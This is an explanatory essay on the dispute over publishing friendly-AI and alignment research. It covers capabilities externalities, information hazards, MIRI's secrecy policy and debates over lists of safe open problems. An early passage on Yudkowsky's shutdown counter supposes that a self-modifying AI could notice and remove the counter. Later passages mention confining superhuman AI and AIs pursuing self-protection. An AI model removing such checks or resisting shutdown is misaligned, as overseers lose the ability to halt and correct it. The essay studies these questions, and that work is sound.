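# Publishing open-ended reasoning about friendly AI designs: the dispute, and what can be shared safely

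## What friendly AI research is, and why publishing it could do harm

Friendly AI research is the study of how to build a very capable artificial intelligence whose behaviour is good for people. It took shape after 2000 around a small American non-profit, the Singularity Institute, and most people who do this work now call it alignment. Since about 2010 they have disagreed about whether to publish it. Anyone who works out how to make a powerful AI safe is likely to learn something about how to build one, and readers can use that part and ignore the safety work. The disagreement is hardest to settle for open-ended reasoning, which is exploratory thinking about a design, written down before the author knows where it leads.

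### Friendly AI, alignment and capabilities

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, according to the history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. The organisation changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, whether they have only just reached that point or are far beyond it. The definition concerns behaviour and does not require any particular internal design, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. Yudkowsky did rule out solutions that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because they would fail in the long run. He also thought it prudent to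 assume that people could not restrain such an AI by force.

One safeguard Yudkowsky proposed was for an AI that rewrites its own code and improves faster than its programmers can follow. A counter would track how many improvements the AI had made without human review. At 50,000, the AI would stop improving itself and call the programmers. At 51,000 it would save its state and shut down, and if it did not, separate code would force the shutdown at 51,050. The counter takes only ordinary programming, but it is difficult to give the AI a reason to want the pause, which it needs because a program that can rewrite itself may eventually notice the counter and remove it.

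Nobody could build an AI from that counter. But Yudkowsky's whole study of how to make AI safe relied on his theory of how AI would work, which he had set out in a companion text of the same year, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*.

The word "alignment" came into use around 2014. In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled that the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested it to MIRI that year. Another asked Russell at an event and reported that he denied coining it. MIRI dropped "value" from "value alignment" so that people would not mistake teaching an AI human values for the whole task. According to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the term took off in 2018, when a new newsletter and a new research forum both adopted it.

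Today alignment usually means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. That is narrower than friendliness, because makers can intend harm. In *AI alignment*, a reference page on LessWrong, Yudkowsky compared alignment to pointing a rocket in a particular direction, which people still have to do after they have built it. In this comparison, the thrust is the AI's capabilities, meaning whatever it is able to do, regardless of its goals.

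In AI research, work on steering a program cannot always be separated from work on making it more powerful. A better account of how a program forms its picture of the world, for example, could help both someone who wants to steer the program and someone who only wants to make it more powerful. Other insights help only with steering, and much of the dispute is about whether anyone can tell the two kinds apart in advance.

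### The worry in its simplest form

Suppose an AI that can do everything a human mind can requires ten discoveries, and a safe one requires those ten plus ten more about goals and how to keep them fixed. Publishing one of the extra ten brings safe AI closer and doesn't help anyone who is content to build without that discovery. Publishing one of the shared ten brings both kinds of AI closer, but it also leaves less time to find the extra ten, because people willing to build without them can start sooner.

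The numbers are invented, but the structure comes from Gooen and Shovelain's 2015 paper, *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can perform all the intellectual tasks a human can. They call it friendly if it has values that humans would favour and unfriendly if it does not. They think the world is much further from understanding how to make a friendly AGI than how to make any AGI at all. If researchers learn to make AGI before they learn to make it friendly, the result is an unfriendly AI, so safety work can do net harm when it also advances AI in general. People in the field call that side effect a capabilities externality.

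Yudkowsky had predicted a similar gap in 2001, though he expected it to open gradually. He reasoned that faster computers make it easier to build an AI because computing power can substitute for some of the builders' intelligence. They do not obviously make it easier to build a friendly one, which he saw as a matter of architecture, content and understanding. He judged that, with the computing power of 2001, inventing AI took more genius than inventing friendliness, but he expected this to reverse later.

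He favoured publication, unlike those who later worried that it could do harm. If money came to matter more than talent in the race to build AI, he wrote, humanity's safety would depend on how widely a workable theory of friendliness had spread among AI researchers. The Singularity Institute therefore tried to spread his paper and its ideas "as widely as possible". He also expected friendliness to take at most a tenth of the programmer-hours needed for the rest of the AI, so a developer who knew the theory would have little reason to leave it out. This argument assumes a theory that works, so it gives little guidance to a researcher whose theory is half finished and still lacks the useful safety part.

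Commenters on Gooen and Shovelain's essay objected to its premise. One, writing as jessicat, thought researchers might be able to reduce friendly AI to an AGI problem by finding a recipe that would produce a friendly system given enough ordinary AI capability. In jessicat's view, nobody had worked on the question enough to rule out that twenty highly competent mathematician-philosophers could find such a recipe in twenty years. If they did, progress in AI capabilities would also help build friendly AI.

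The same commenter still wanted the people developing strong AI capabilities to publish nothing about them. The commenter argued that the recipe would need those capabilities to run on, and that anyone else who had them could build an unfriendly AI. One of the essay's authors replied that such secrets would be the most dangerous of all time, and doubted that anyone could keep them for more than about twenty years.

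Another reply challenged the assumption that whichever threshold is reached first decides the outcome. The two-threshold model is not much use if people have a long time to work with an AGI as it develops and can correct it as they go. The simple argument depends more on this assumption than on the exact length of either list. Publishing a discovery too early is a setback if there is time to repair mistakes, but could be fatal otherwise.

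### What there is to publish

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined an information hazard (often shortened to "infohazard") as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogued such risks without trying to measure how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of openness, so calling something an infohazard does not settle whether to publish it. His catalogue is useful here because he sorted the hazards partly by the form the information takes, and research on friendly AI comes in several forms.

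Working code is the most concrete of them. It resembles what Bostrom called a data hazard, which is specific information that a recipient can use more or less as it stands. His example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. But developers can run code before releasing it and measure whether it makes an AI system more capable, and by how much.

A finished theorem or method contains a definite claim, even if there may be no program to run. Researchers can show it privately to someone who builds AI systems and ask what else that person could do with it. That is a clear question, though the person may answer it wrongly.

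A problem statement, such as how an AI that rewrites its own code could keep its original goals, gives away very little technique, but it can direct effort. Bostrom used the term "attention hazard" for the risk of drawing attention to a potent possibility, even one that is already public. Someone looking for something to exploit faces a long search, and pointing them to a possibility shortens that search. For friendly AI, this effect is mostly welcome because researchers want more people to work on their problems. The attention is a risk only if the question also points towards a better way of building AI.

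A half-formed line of thought is harder to judge than any of these because it has no result to inspect. Neither its author nor an outside reviewer can list the uses of a conclusion that nobody has reached, yet it may contain enough to help someone else reach that conclusion first. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard, and his example is the thought of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. A suitably prepared developer may need only that thought as guidance to work out the details. A safety researcher may drop a line of reasoning because it does not lead to safety, but a reader with an engineering team could follow the same reasoning to a different result.

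In the discussion of Gooen and Shovelain's essay, jessicat illustrated the hoped-for reduction with a proposal called "reflective automated philosophy". A developer might implement it with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding what it does well. jessicat said that the proposal had problems and might not work. If it did work, any advance in reinforcement learning would probably benefit it. The proposal was hard to classify at that stage because it might have turned a safety problem into an ordinary one, led researchers to improve reinforcement learning for everybody, or come to nothing.

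Unfinished reasoning also benefits most from being shared, because criticism can still change its direction. Researchers therefore most want readers when they know least about what those readers might do with the work. Bostrom noted that people who get a good idea will be tempted to share it, and may create a hazard by doing so. He also pointed out that clumsy suppression can backfire, since an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. In 2018, MIRI decided to keep its results inside the organisation by default.

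### Which technology comes first

The worry builds on an older argument about the order of inventions. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that nobody can reliably prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that governments and researchers can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what sequence. He said they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others, an approach he called differential technological development. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccine research while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

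For AI, the rule is to get alignment before strong capabilities, but it is less helpful for a result that contributes to both. Bostrom treated a development that advances offence and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country made it. In the example of the ten and the twenty discoveries, a result that advances both projects by one step is not neutral, because the unsafe project had fewer steps left. The analogy with weapons and vaccines therefore fails for results that contribute to both alignment and capabilities, which are the ones friendly AI researchers need advice about.

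In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human level, among the technologies worth speeding up. He argued that the world would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could help against other threats, such as destructive self-replicating nanotechnology. Yudkowsky held a similar view in 2001, when he wanted friendly AI to come before the other powerful technologies. On this reasoning, bringing AI forward counts partly in a paper's favour. The case for withholding such a paper therefore also depends on judging that extra years for alignment research are worth more than early help with everything else.

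### Misuse and trade secrets

Friendly AI researchers fear that publishing their work could lead to harm that nobody intends. The person who builds an unsafe AI may be a conscientious engineer at a respectable laboratory who expects it to cure diseases but lacks the discoveries that would have made it safe. Screening readers for bad intentions would not exclude that engineer. Laboratories also keep research from criminals and competitors, but those precautions address different worries. Bostrom used the term "enemy hazard" for information that strengthens somebody who threatens us. His example is a burglar who learns when a family will be out, and a more serious one is a terrorist who has the recipe for a pathogen. The nearest entry in his typology to the friendly AI worry is probably "development hazard", which he lists separately from the adversarial risks.

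Commercial secrecy protects a firm's position in the market, which would weaken if another firm obtained its knowledge. Bostrom calls this risk an intellectual property hazard. Secrecy about friendly AI research is meant to help prevent an unsafe AI, which would harm everyone, including the firm that built it. One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whom the holder of a secret would be willing to tell. A company guards a trade secret most closely from firms that do the same work, whereas Gooen and Shovelain thought that organisations working on friendly AI could share high-risk findings with each other, provided that nothing leaked to a group that might build an AGI.

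A laboratory that sells AI may have both commercial and safety reasons for keeping a training method secret, and outsiders cannot easily tell which decided the matter. Trade secrecy may also achieve some of what safety researchers want. Gooen and Shovelain counted it as good news that technology companies do much hard AI work without publishing it.

The question matters in 2026 because AI systems now do a growing share of the research. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explained that "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* noted that the company acknowledged the field has no standard way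 to measure this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk. Even as a rough guide, the figure suggests that turning someone else's half-formed idea into a working system may soon take far less human labour than it did when the dispute began.

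## Insights that only help align an AI, and insights that also help build one

An insight helps only with alignment if it would save no work for a developer who wants a powerful AI and does not care what goals it ends up with. It also helps with capabilities if it would shorten that developer's remaining work or open a route to powerful AI that the developer did not have. Gooen and Shovelain turned this difference into a ratio in 2015, but calculating it requires first deciding which results count on each side.

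### Two comparisons from mathematics

Nate Soares (2018), then the head of MIRI, illustrated the difference with interval arithmetic and probability theory.

Interval arithmetic is a way of calculating with ranges, for people who know a quantity only roughly. Suppose an engineer needs the square root of a number between 4 and 9. An ordinary program uses a single guess, such as 6.5, and returns about 2.55 with no indication of how wrong that might be. An interval program takes the root of both ends and returns the range from 2 to 3, which must contain the true answer because larger numbers have larger square roots. If the engineer then subtracts a quantity between 1 and 2, the smallest possible result is 2 − 2 = 0 and the largest is 3 − 1 = 2, so the program returns the range from 0 to 2.

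Computers store a limited number of digits, so the program also has to round outwards. To two decimal places, the square root of a number between 2 and 3 lies between 1.41 and 1.74. Ordinary rounding would make the upper bound 1.73, which is slightly less than the square root of 3.

A program that uses interval arithmetic takes two square roots where an ordinary program takes one, so the method doesn't make the calculation faster. Soares said the only reason to use it is to make sure that the error is no larger than the user assumed. Someone who discovered it would have a new way of doing arithmetic, with no risk of speeding up matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computing in a modern neural network. Soares thought that if alignment insights turned out to be like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible, especially once they were easy to explain, so that the people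 building AI would adopt them.

Soares pointed out that probability theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and that they still think about their algorithms in its terms. This is so even though probability theory does not by itself enable anyone to sort pictures of cats from other pictures, and an engineer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability.

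For example, an image classifier typically divides a total of 1 among the possible labels, such as 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". If the picture shows a cat, the training program penalises the network by the negative logarithm of 0.7, which is about 0.36. Had the network given "cat" 0.9, the penalty would have been about 0.11. An engineer can copy this formula out of a textbook, but its justification comes from probability theory. If the shares are treated as probabilities, the network with the lowest total penalty is the one that makes the correct labels most likely.

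In 1900, the theory of probability did not make any thinking machine possible. Its effect came much later, through the ideas it gave other people. Soares thought it was "much less clear" whether spreading alignment insights of this kind widely would do good, though he did not conclude that MIRI should withhold them. He also thought it very difficult to predict which ideas an insight might lead to, and this was one of MIRI's reasons for keeping results private by default.

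These comparisons are easier to make for old mathematics than for new. Everybody can see what probability theory led to, because machine learning now exists. Interval arithmetic looks safe for a better reason than hindsight, since calculating two bounds takes more work than calculating one number. But that reason covers only its direct use. An engineer could, in principle, use a guaranteed error bound to find that some calculation tolerates coarser numbers, which take less computation to process. That side effect is small and fairly easy to foresee, whereas probability theory had uses that nobody could have listed in advance.

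### Muehlhauser's argument about architectures

Before Soares sorted insights by what they might lead to, Luke Muehlhauser (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, had sorted open research problems by subject. *So You Want to Save the World* divided them into safe architectures, safe goals and strategy. Muehlhauser called the list very preliminary.

Architecture problems concern the AI's design, including how to confine an AI and how to build one that can hold and keep a safe set of goals. Goal problems concern what those goals should be. Strategy problems cover forecasting, funding, arms races and relations with governments. Muehlhauser also classed the question of which problems are safe to discuss as a strategy problem, and compared it to a debate at the time about whether a scientist should publish the discovery of a virus that could kill half of humanity.

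He thought the question was especially thorny for AI because of the architecture problems. His argument takes two sentences, partly credited to the researcher Daniel Dewey, and contains four claims:

1. Most of the architecture work, once complete, would bring both friendly and unfriendly AI closer.
2. It would make unfriendly AI in particular easier to develop.
3. Nobody can develop any kind of friendly AI without it.
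4. If nobody does it, people can develop only unfriendly AI.

Friendly AI seemed to Muehlhauser to require work on architecture. If he was right, safety researchers can't escape the problem by avoiding that work. Somebody would then have to do it, unless everyone stopped developing AI, because any AI built without it would be unfriendly.

This argument does not show that anyone should publish the work, because a closed group could do it and keep it secret until the group had a friendly design. It also does not show when the work should be done. Researchers could work on goals first and leave the architecture until later, which would cause little delay if the goals took longer anyway. Muehlhauser soon proposed a middle course in *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”*, where he suggested a public document on the open problems but wanted much of the technical agenda to stay secret.

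The word "most" also matters, because some questions about architectures are exceptions. One is how to confine a superhuman AI. Another is which subsidiary goals, such as protecting itself and acquiring resources, a superintelligence would probably have whatever its main goal. Answers to either would give our indifferent developer very little help in building such an AI. A researcher who treated the whole category as dangerous would withhold some of the most useful warnings.

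Muehlhauser's argument also differs from the example of the ten and the twenty discoveries, in which every builder needs the shared ones. In his argument, people can build unfriendly AI without the architecture work. Keeping that work secret denies them a shortcut, but it doesn't affect builders who are using a different approach.

Soares later said that, as far as he could tell, humanity can reach AGI without coherent concepts of things like "optimization". It can get there by hill-climbing, which means making many changes and keeping those that improve results. Evolution produced human intelligence this way, without any model of the process. This supports Muehlhauser's claim that unfriendly AI is possible without the architecture work. It also makes Muehlhauser's other claim, that the work would help unfriendly AI, less certain, since people who improve their systems by trial and error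 may have no use for a theory of how those systems should work.

One problem on the list was how an AI should handle uncertainty about mathematical statements that it has not proved or disproved. MIRI later developed logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to such statements. Soares wrote in 2018 that machine learning researchers were not using it, and that it had never been meant for them to use. A few years without uptake is weak evidence about an insight that might work like probability theory, but it does show that a result can belong to the architecture category without immediately helping builders.

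### How much of friendly AI is simply AI

Yudkowsky apparently thought that the shared part was large. According to a second-hand report by a critic of the Singularity Institute, in an online discussion of its plans, he told the institute's 2011 Singularity Summit that most of what one must know to build friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AGI, and that the specifically friendly parts are the smaller share. The discussion thread *Official Videos from the Singularity Summit* lists the talk as "Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence".

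The critic argued that if the work was mostly about AGI, academics in AI should have been able to recognise good work from the institute, and that they had not. A defender of the institute repeated the remark without disputing it, and replied that Yudkowsky had been busy with other writing and was reluctant to release anything he thought relevant to building AGI. On that account, the overlap between safety and capabilities also made it harder for outsiders to judge the research.

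The remark fits with a comment, apparently by Yudkowsky, under his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Replying to Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, the commenter wrote that friendly AI problems are AGI problems of a particular style, in which large classes of possible designs are ruled out as unstable. The commenter also wrote that doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI". If so, a researcher cannot finish the intelligent part, publish the friendly part separately and expect others to attach it to their own systems.

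This does not show that most friendly AI research speeds up unfriendly AI. Building a friendly AGI may require a more rigorous understanding than anybody needs to build an unfriendly one. People often build things that work before they understand them well enough to guarantee how they will behave. In Yudkowsky's view, too, a proof that a design would lose its goals is mainly useful to someone who wants to avoid that outcome. A very capable design that did keep its goals would be riskier to share, because a reader could copy it and supply different goals.

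Nobody at MIRI claimed to know how much of the work serves only safety. In *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a participant from MIRI wondered how much more effort a friendly AI would take beyond what was needed to reach AGI. The participant did not expect to find out through philosophical reasoning alone. This makes it hard to decide whether to publish, because researchers may have to do much of the work before they can tell how much of it is safe to share.

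### Usable, needed, or found anyway

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "this would help people build AI" as a single claim. It can mean that builders could use an insight, that they need it, or that they would not have it soon without the safety researchers. One of these can be true when another is false, and each affects the decision to publish differently.

Whether builders can use an insight depends partly on how much time they have. Soares noted that if deep learning were about to produce AGI, MIRI's theoretical results would be unlikely to influence capabilities research much. An abstract idea may need years of development before it improves any system. The same idea would be more dangerous if AGI were decades away, since builders would have time to develop it. Soares thought it plausible that AGI would arrive soon, but did not want to commit MIRI to a policy that was safe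 only if it did.

Builders need an insight if every feasible route to powerful AI depends on it. Secrecy is most effective for such insights, because it can block builders until they make the discovery themselves. Evolution produced human intelligence without a theory of intelligence, which suggests that builders do not need one either. But an insight they do not need may still save them a great deal of time. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to people, and a good theory might replace a long stretch of trial and error. Publishing an insight can therefore do harm even if builders could manage without it.

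The remaining issue is how soon builders would find the insight on their own, because that limits the harm of publishing it. Suppose they would find it in four years. If a safety researcher publishes it today, builders gain at most four years, since by then they would have had it anyway, along with everything else they had learned in the meantime. They may gain far less if something else, such as a shortage of computing power, is holding them up. The same limit applies to the insight's later consequences, which also arrive at most four years early.

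Independent discovery also weakens the case for waiting. Soares counted it among the drawbacks of MIRI's policy, because the longer an organisation withholds a finding, the more likely others are to waste effort duplicating the work. That effort is a real loss if the finding mostly helps alignment. Withholding a finding that mostly helps capabilities delays others only until they discover it themselves.

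A small safety organisation has reason to choose problems on which this ceiling is high. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives four criteria for choosing topics, which should be tractable, uncrowded, focused, and impossible to hand over to forerunners of the eventual AI. Working on uncrowded problems is a sensible way for a few people to make a difference, but it also means that if one of their results turns out to help builders, nobody else was about to publish it.

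### Three problems from the 2011 list

Muehlhauser's categories suggest that goal problems are safer to discuss than architecture problems. Extrapolating human values, which he listed under goals, is a good test of this. It means working out what people would want if, for example, they knew more and had longer to think. Muehlhauser judged that philosophers had mostly shown that certain approaches fail, and that nobody had a plausible method. A correct account of which values to extrapolate, and how, would be useless to our indifferent developer.

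Putting the account into practice is less clearly safe. An AI has to learn what people want, probably by observing what they do, before it can extrapolate those wants. A utility function can represent what someone wants by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers more. A commenter on the *Official Videos* thread thought it rather trivial to get some utility function from observations, and that the hard part was compressing the result. If a shopper makes a thousand choices, for instance, compression means replacing the list with a short rule such as "buys the cheapest brand, except for coffee", which can also predict the next choice. The commenter pointed out that building machine intelligence requires general-purpose compression anyway.

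If that is right, insights about the learning machinery also help build an AI, and only insights about what it should learn are specific to alignment. But the commenter made choosing what to learn sound too easy. Muehlhauser noted that people do not seem to have coherent utility functions and that existing methods extract preferences only within a narrow range. A program that compresses somebody's choices will reproduce their mistakes along with their wishes, and better compression doesn't solve the alignment problem of deciding which choices were mistakes.

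Studying goals can require dangerous research even if the question itself is harmless. Muehlhauser thought the best path might be to upload some people, or run detailed copies of their minds on computers, so that they could reason about their preferences more quickly. He warned that research on uploading could produce dangerous AI modelled on the brain before the work was finished. He included this warning in the goals category, so he knew that a problem's subject does not settle whether work on it is safe.

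Keeping a goal stable when the AI's picture of the world changes is an architecture problem. Muehlhauser took it from a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc, who observed that an agent's goal may be undefined once the agent has replaced its description of the world. For example, an AI's makers might believe, as many scientists did in the eighteenth century, that heat is a fluid, and tell the AI to keep a certain amount of it in a house. If the AI then discovers that heat is the motion of molecules, its new picture of the world contains no such fluid. The AI needs a way to work out which feature of the new picture its makers would have cared about.

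Unlike our developer, real developers usually care whether the AI keeps the house warm, because they want a product that keeps doing its job as it learns. They could use a solution, and a method for translating between two pictures of the world might also help an AI carry over what it had learned from one to the other. But they may not need one, because developers who train a system by rewarding good performance never have to write down a goal in terms of fluids or molecules. Muehlhauser objected that such agents would diverge from human wishes. That gives a safety researcher a reason to want a different design, but it won't delay a developer who is satisfied with the rewards.

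Computable approximations of Bayesian inference are the clearest case of a construction problem on a list of safety problems. Bayesian inference is the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Applying it exactly becomes impractical as the number of facts grows, because 30 yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways, and the number of combinations for 300 has 91 digits. Muehlhauser cited proofs that exact inference in unrestricted networks of such facts is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Approximating the answer is also NP-hard, so researchers look for methods that work well enough on the cases they encounter.

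He included the problem because a friendly AI needs an accurate model of the world to succeed in doing friendly things, but an unfriendly AI needs one just as much. A better approximation would improve the AI's predictions whatever it used them for, and the method would not by itself make the AI safer.

Other researchers were already working on it, however. Muehlhauser listed three existing approaches, all from published research in statistics and computer science: random sampling, solving a simpler version of the problem, and passing local estimates around a network. AI builders could use a new method of this kind more directly than anything else on his list, but they were also likely to find one themselves. A Singularity Institute paper would have sped up AI development appreciably only if the institute's few researchers had found something that this much larger field was going to miss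 for years.

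## Lists of problems thought safe to discuss in public

In 2012 the Singularity Institute still had no public research agenda, although that was usually the first thing people asked for when they came to care about friendly AI. Muehlhauser's *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* would have given them part of one. He wanted to keep much of the agenda secret, for the same reasons that someone might hide the DNA of a synthesised supervirus. But he named five problems that he thought a broad research community could safely work on, and said there were several more.

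Muehlhauser had first suggested such a document as an intern in April 2011. Under the 2012 plan, Yudkowsky would spend a month describing the problems in blog posts, and a team of about ten would then take several months to put them into academic form. Muehlhauser budgeted $40,000, two months of Yudkowsky's time and 150 hours of his own. That was a lot for a small charity to spend on describing problems, so secrecy was probably not the only reason no one had written the agenda.

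### Five problems for a public list

Two of the five problems are about improving Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It combines the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. After the digits 01010101, for example, a short program that keeps repeating "01" predicts a 0. A longer program might print those eight digits and then only 1s. If it needs ten more bits, its weight is 1,024 times smaller, so the method strongly favours the 0.

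A second-order version would state its hypotheses in second-order logic, which allows claims about all properties of things as well as about all things. Muehlhauser explained in his 2011 list that such a method could represent universes with time machines, or with hypercomputers, which would calculate what no ordinary computer can.

The non-Cartesian version of Solomonoff induction would treat the predictor as part of the world it predicts. The standard version places the predictor outside that world, much as Descartes separated the mind from the body. A real AI is a machine that somebody can unplug, and its predictions should allow for that.

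The next problem was to derive a utility function from psychologically realistic models of how people decide, which might help separate their wishes from their mistakes. Muehlhauser also wanted formal accounts of value extrapolation, and pointed to an attempt by the researcher Paul Christiano.

The last of the five problems was to develop economic models of self-improving systems. An AI that can improve itself resembles a firm that reinvests its profits, so an economist could study how quickly the AI's abilities would grow and what would limit them. The 2011 list suggested that such models might also help predict whether one AI project would outpace all the others.

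### A specification nobody can run

Most of these problems fit Muehlhauser's 2011 division. He put the two about human values under goals and the economic models under strategy. Second-order Solomonoff induction fits less well. *So You Want to Save the World* lists it among the architecture problems, most of which he expected to make unfriendly AI easier to build. The non-Cartesian version presumably belongs there too, since it also concerns how an AI should form beliefs.

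Muehlhauser's 2011 list contains a distinction that would explain the choice. It separates improving Solomonoff induction from searching for computable approximations to the improved version. The 2012 proposal was to explain only the improvement. Muehlhauser may instead have been inconsistent or changed his mind.

The difference is large in practice because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. No general procedure can determine which of infinitely many programs will ever produce an output, as the induction requires. A developer who reads the definition learns what ideal prediction would be, but not how to get a machine to do it. This suggests a finer test than the subject of a problem, which is whether anyone could run the result. A specification that nobody can run could then be published, but a runnable algorithm would be held back. Muehlhauser did not state this test, so it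 is only a guess at his reasoning.

The test has a weakness, because a specification can still influence later programs, as probability theory did. Someone who knows what ideal prediction looks like can choose shortcuts with the ideal in mind.

This weakness probably matters less for the second-order version, because a developer with ordinary computers and data can ignore time machines and hypercomputers. The non-Cartesian version is closer to practical engineering, since a robot's designer may well want the robot's predictions to account for its battery and memory.

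The same issue came up much later in a discussion of *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*. One participant had argued that capabilities research is bad in itself because it directly involves building a dangerous thing. Another asked about a theoretical advance that would be very useful for capabilities but wouldn't involve building anything. The second participant added that even a finished system does harm only if other people respond badly, for example by deploying it too early or failing to secure it. If so, a specification that nobody can run is further from causing harm than an algorithm, but it could still lead to harm through what other people do with it.

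One hostile reader of the 2012 proposal thought a different item on the list was the dangerous one. Existing programs maximise abstract mathematical functions, as a chess program does when it looks for the best-scoring move. The reader argued that constructing a utility function that instead defined real quantities in the physical world would be "a step towards robot apocalypse", but did not expect the institute to succeed.

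This objection applies better to one of the 2011 architecture problems, how to give an AI a utility function over the external world. A psychological account of what people want need not include a way to make a machine pursue it. But a complete solution to the problem on Muehlhauser's list would have to connect human wishes with things that actually exist, which would raise the architecture problem too, so people could easily disagree about the boundary between the two.

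### Whether a question can be dangerous

The supervirus comparison fits answers better than questions, which give away very little technique.

A reader of *Open Problems*, an earlier LessWrong post about defining the problems of friendly AI in public, raised a concern about publishing questions as well. The reader wrote that the Manhattan Project would surely never have published a list of questions whose answers would let someone build a nuclear bomb. The reader asked whether the institute meant to list everything that stood between it and a friendly AI, or only related problems whose answers would pose no significant danger.

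The post's author hoped not to publish problem definitions that increased existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) and planned to publish ones that decreased it. When the reader pressed the point, the author had nothing more substantive to offer and knew of no change in strategy. The aim was sensible, but the author gave no method for telling harmful definitions from helpful ones.

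A rival project could learn from a full list which obstacles remain and, from what it omits, which ones somebody has already overcome. A partial list reveals less but is a worse guide for researchers. *Open Problems* set out to explain how each problem interacts with the others, which is difficult if some are secret.

A problem might also be safe to name but less safe to define precisely. Muehlhauser wrote in 2011 that finding a precise mathematical statement was part of solving each of these problems, and the 2012 document was supposed to define them as formally as possible. The 2011 list, which described most of the architecture problems informally, was already public, so the institute presumably still had to protect only the formal versions and any progress on them.

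A critic in a later online discussion objected to comparing AGI research with research on dangerous viruses. The critic argued that biologists know enough about influenza to say which research on it is dangerous, but that AGI research was nowhere near that stage. The critic compared the demand for caution to telling Dmitri Ivanovsky in 1892, when the study of viruses was only beginning, to stop until he knew that his research was safe. This is a fair objection to a broad ban, but it also counts against a list of safe problems, because anyone who knows too little to identify the dangerous problems has little basis for calling the others safe.

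The institute also could not simply publish a list of topics that nobody may discuss. One reader remarked in 2012 that such a list would itself be an attention hazard. Muehlhauser came close to this difficulty in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a collection of strategic questions, because he could hardly ask whether topics were safe to discuss without naming them. He asked about decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose between actions; acausal trade, meaning cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can reason about each other; and questions involving government intervention.

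### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had helped develop decision theory on LessWrong, raised a more general objection. In 2012, participants there were discussing whether a friendly AI project might resemble the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where eminent scholars pursue their own research without having to teach. Dai asked how anybody would maintain secrecy in such a place. Muehlhauser answered that researchers there could work only on relatively safe problems, such as coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for basing an AI's goals on extrapolated human values.

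Dai doubted that anyone could confine the work in this way, first because it is hard to know in advance whether a problem is safe. Muehlhauser's list depends on that judgement, which someone has to make before the research has produced any results.

A mistake would matter less if researchers could stop as soon as they noticed it. Dai thought that research is hard to stop or even slow down once it has momentum. He had become concerned that decision theory might be dangerous, but wrote, "I'm having trouble getting even myself to stop". When someone later asked why he was due to attend a MIRI workshop despite his concerns, he answered that he was human.

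Dai also argued that safe and unsafe problems are connected, so people who work on one kind will become interested in the other. To extrapolate what people want, researchers need to understand what a preference is, which leads to decision theory. Decision theory in turn seems to require an account of logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about unproved mathematical statements, a problem Muehlhauser had listed in 2011. An agent trying to predict what another program will do may have to act before it can finish the necessary calculation. In Muehlhauser's scheme, this chain starts with a goal problem and ends with an architecture problem.

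Finally, Dai doubted that every researcher would be discreet. An institute might choose its first staff for their conscientiousness, but their publications would attract people it had not chosen. Some of these people would reveal unsafe results by accident, and others would publish them to gain an academic reputation.

If Dai was right, a list of safe problems gives the institute much less control than it appears to, because the institute cannot decide which questions readers will take up after the ones it explains. The objection can hold even if every problem on the list is safe in itself, but only if the later problems are dangerous. Dai suspected this was true of decision theory but had not shown it.

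Muehlhauser said that he and Yudkowsky both accepted Dai's points. Yudkowsky seemed set on a small closed team, while Muehlhauser was still looking for alternatives. This puzzled Dai, because the institute was supporting research associates who were free to publish, and nobody had raised these problems when it discussed whether to publish papers on a decision theory. Dai admitted that he had thought of the general form of the objection only the day before. Muehlhauser replied that open work had benefits as well as costs.

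### Open work first, closed work later

Vladimir Nesov, another participant, wanted those benefits but still wanted the project to end up closed. He agreed that an open project would be a bad idea once somebody was close to building an AI. But he thought a project closed from the beginning would probably never get going, and that an open one was likely to develop the necessary theory faster.

The open work would help the later closed project by showing when researchers understood well enough what that project should do, and by building up enough theory to persuade talented young mathematicians to join. Nesov concluded that there must be some best moment to stop encouraging open research. He thought this moment had not come, since he rated the existing theory as "nil".

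Dai's first objection was that Nesov assumed there would be a final stage. People might decide never to build a friendly AI directly, and instead wait until they could make humans more intelligent or upload them (whole brain emulation). Open research would then bring its risks without ever contributing to a closed project.

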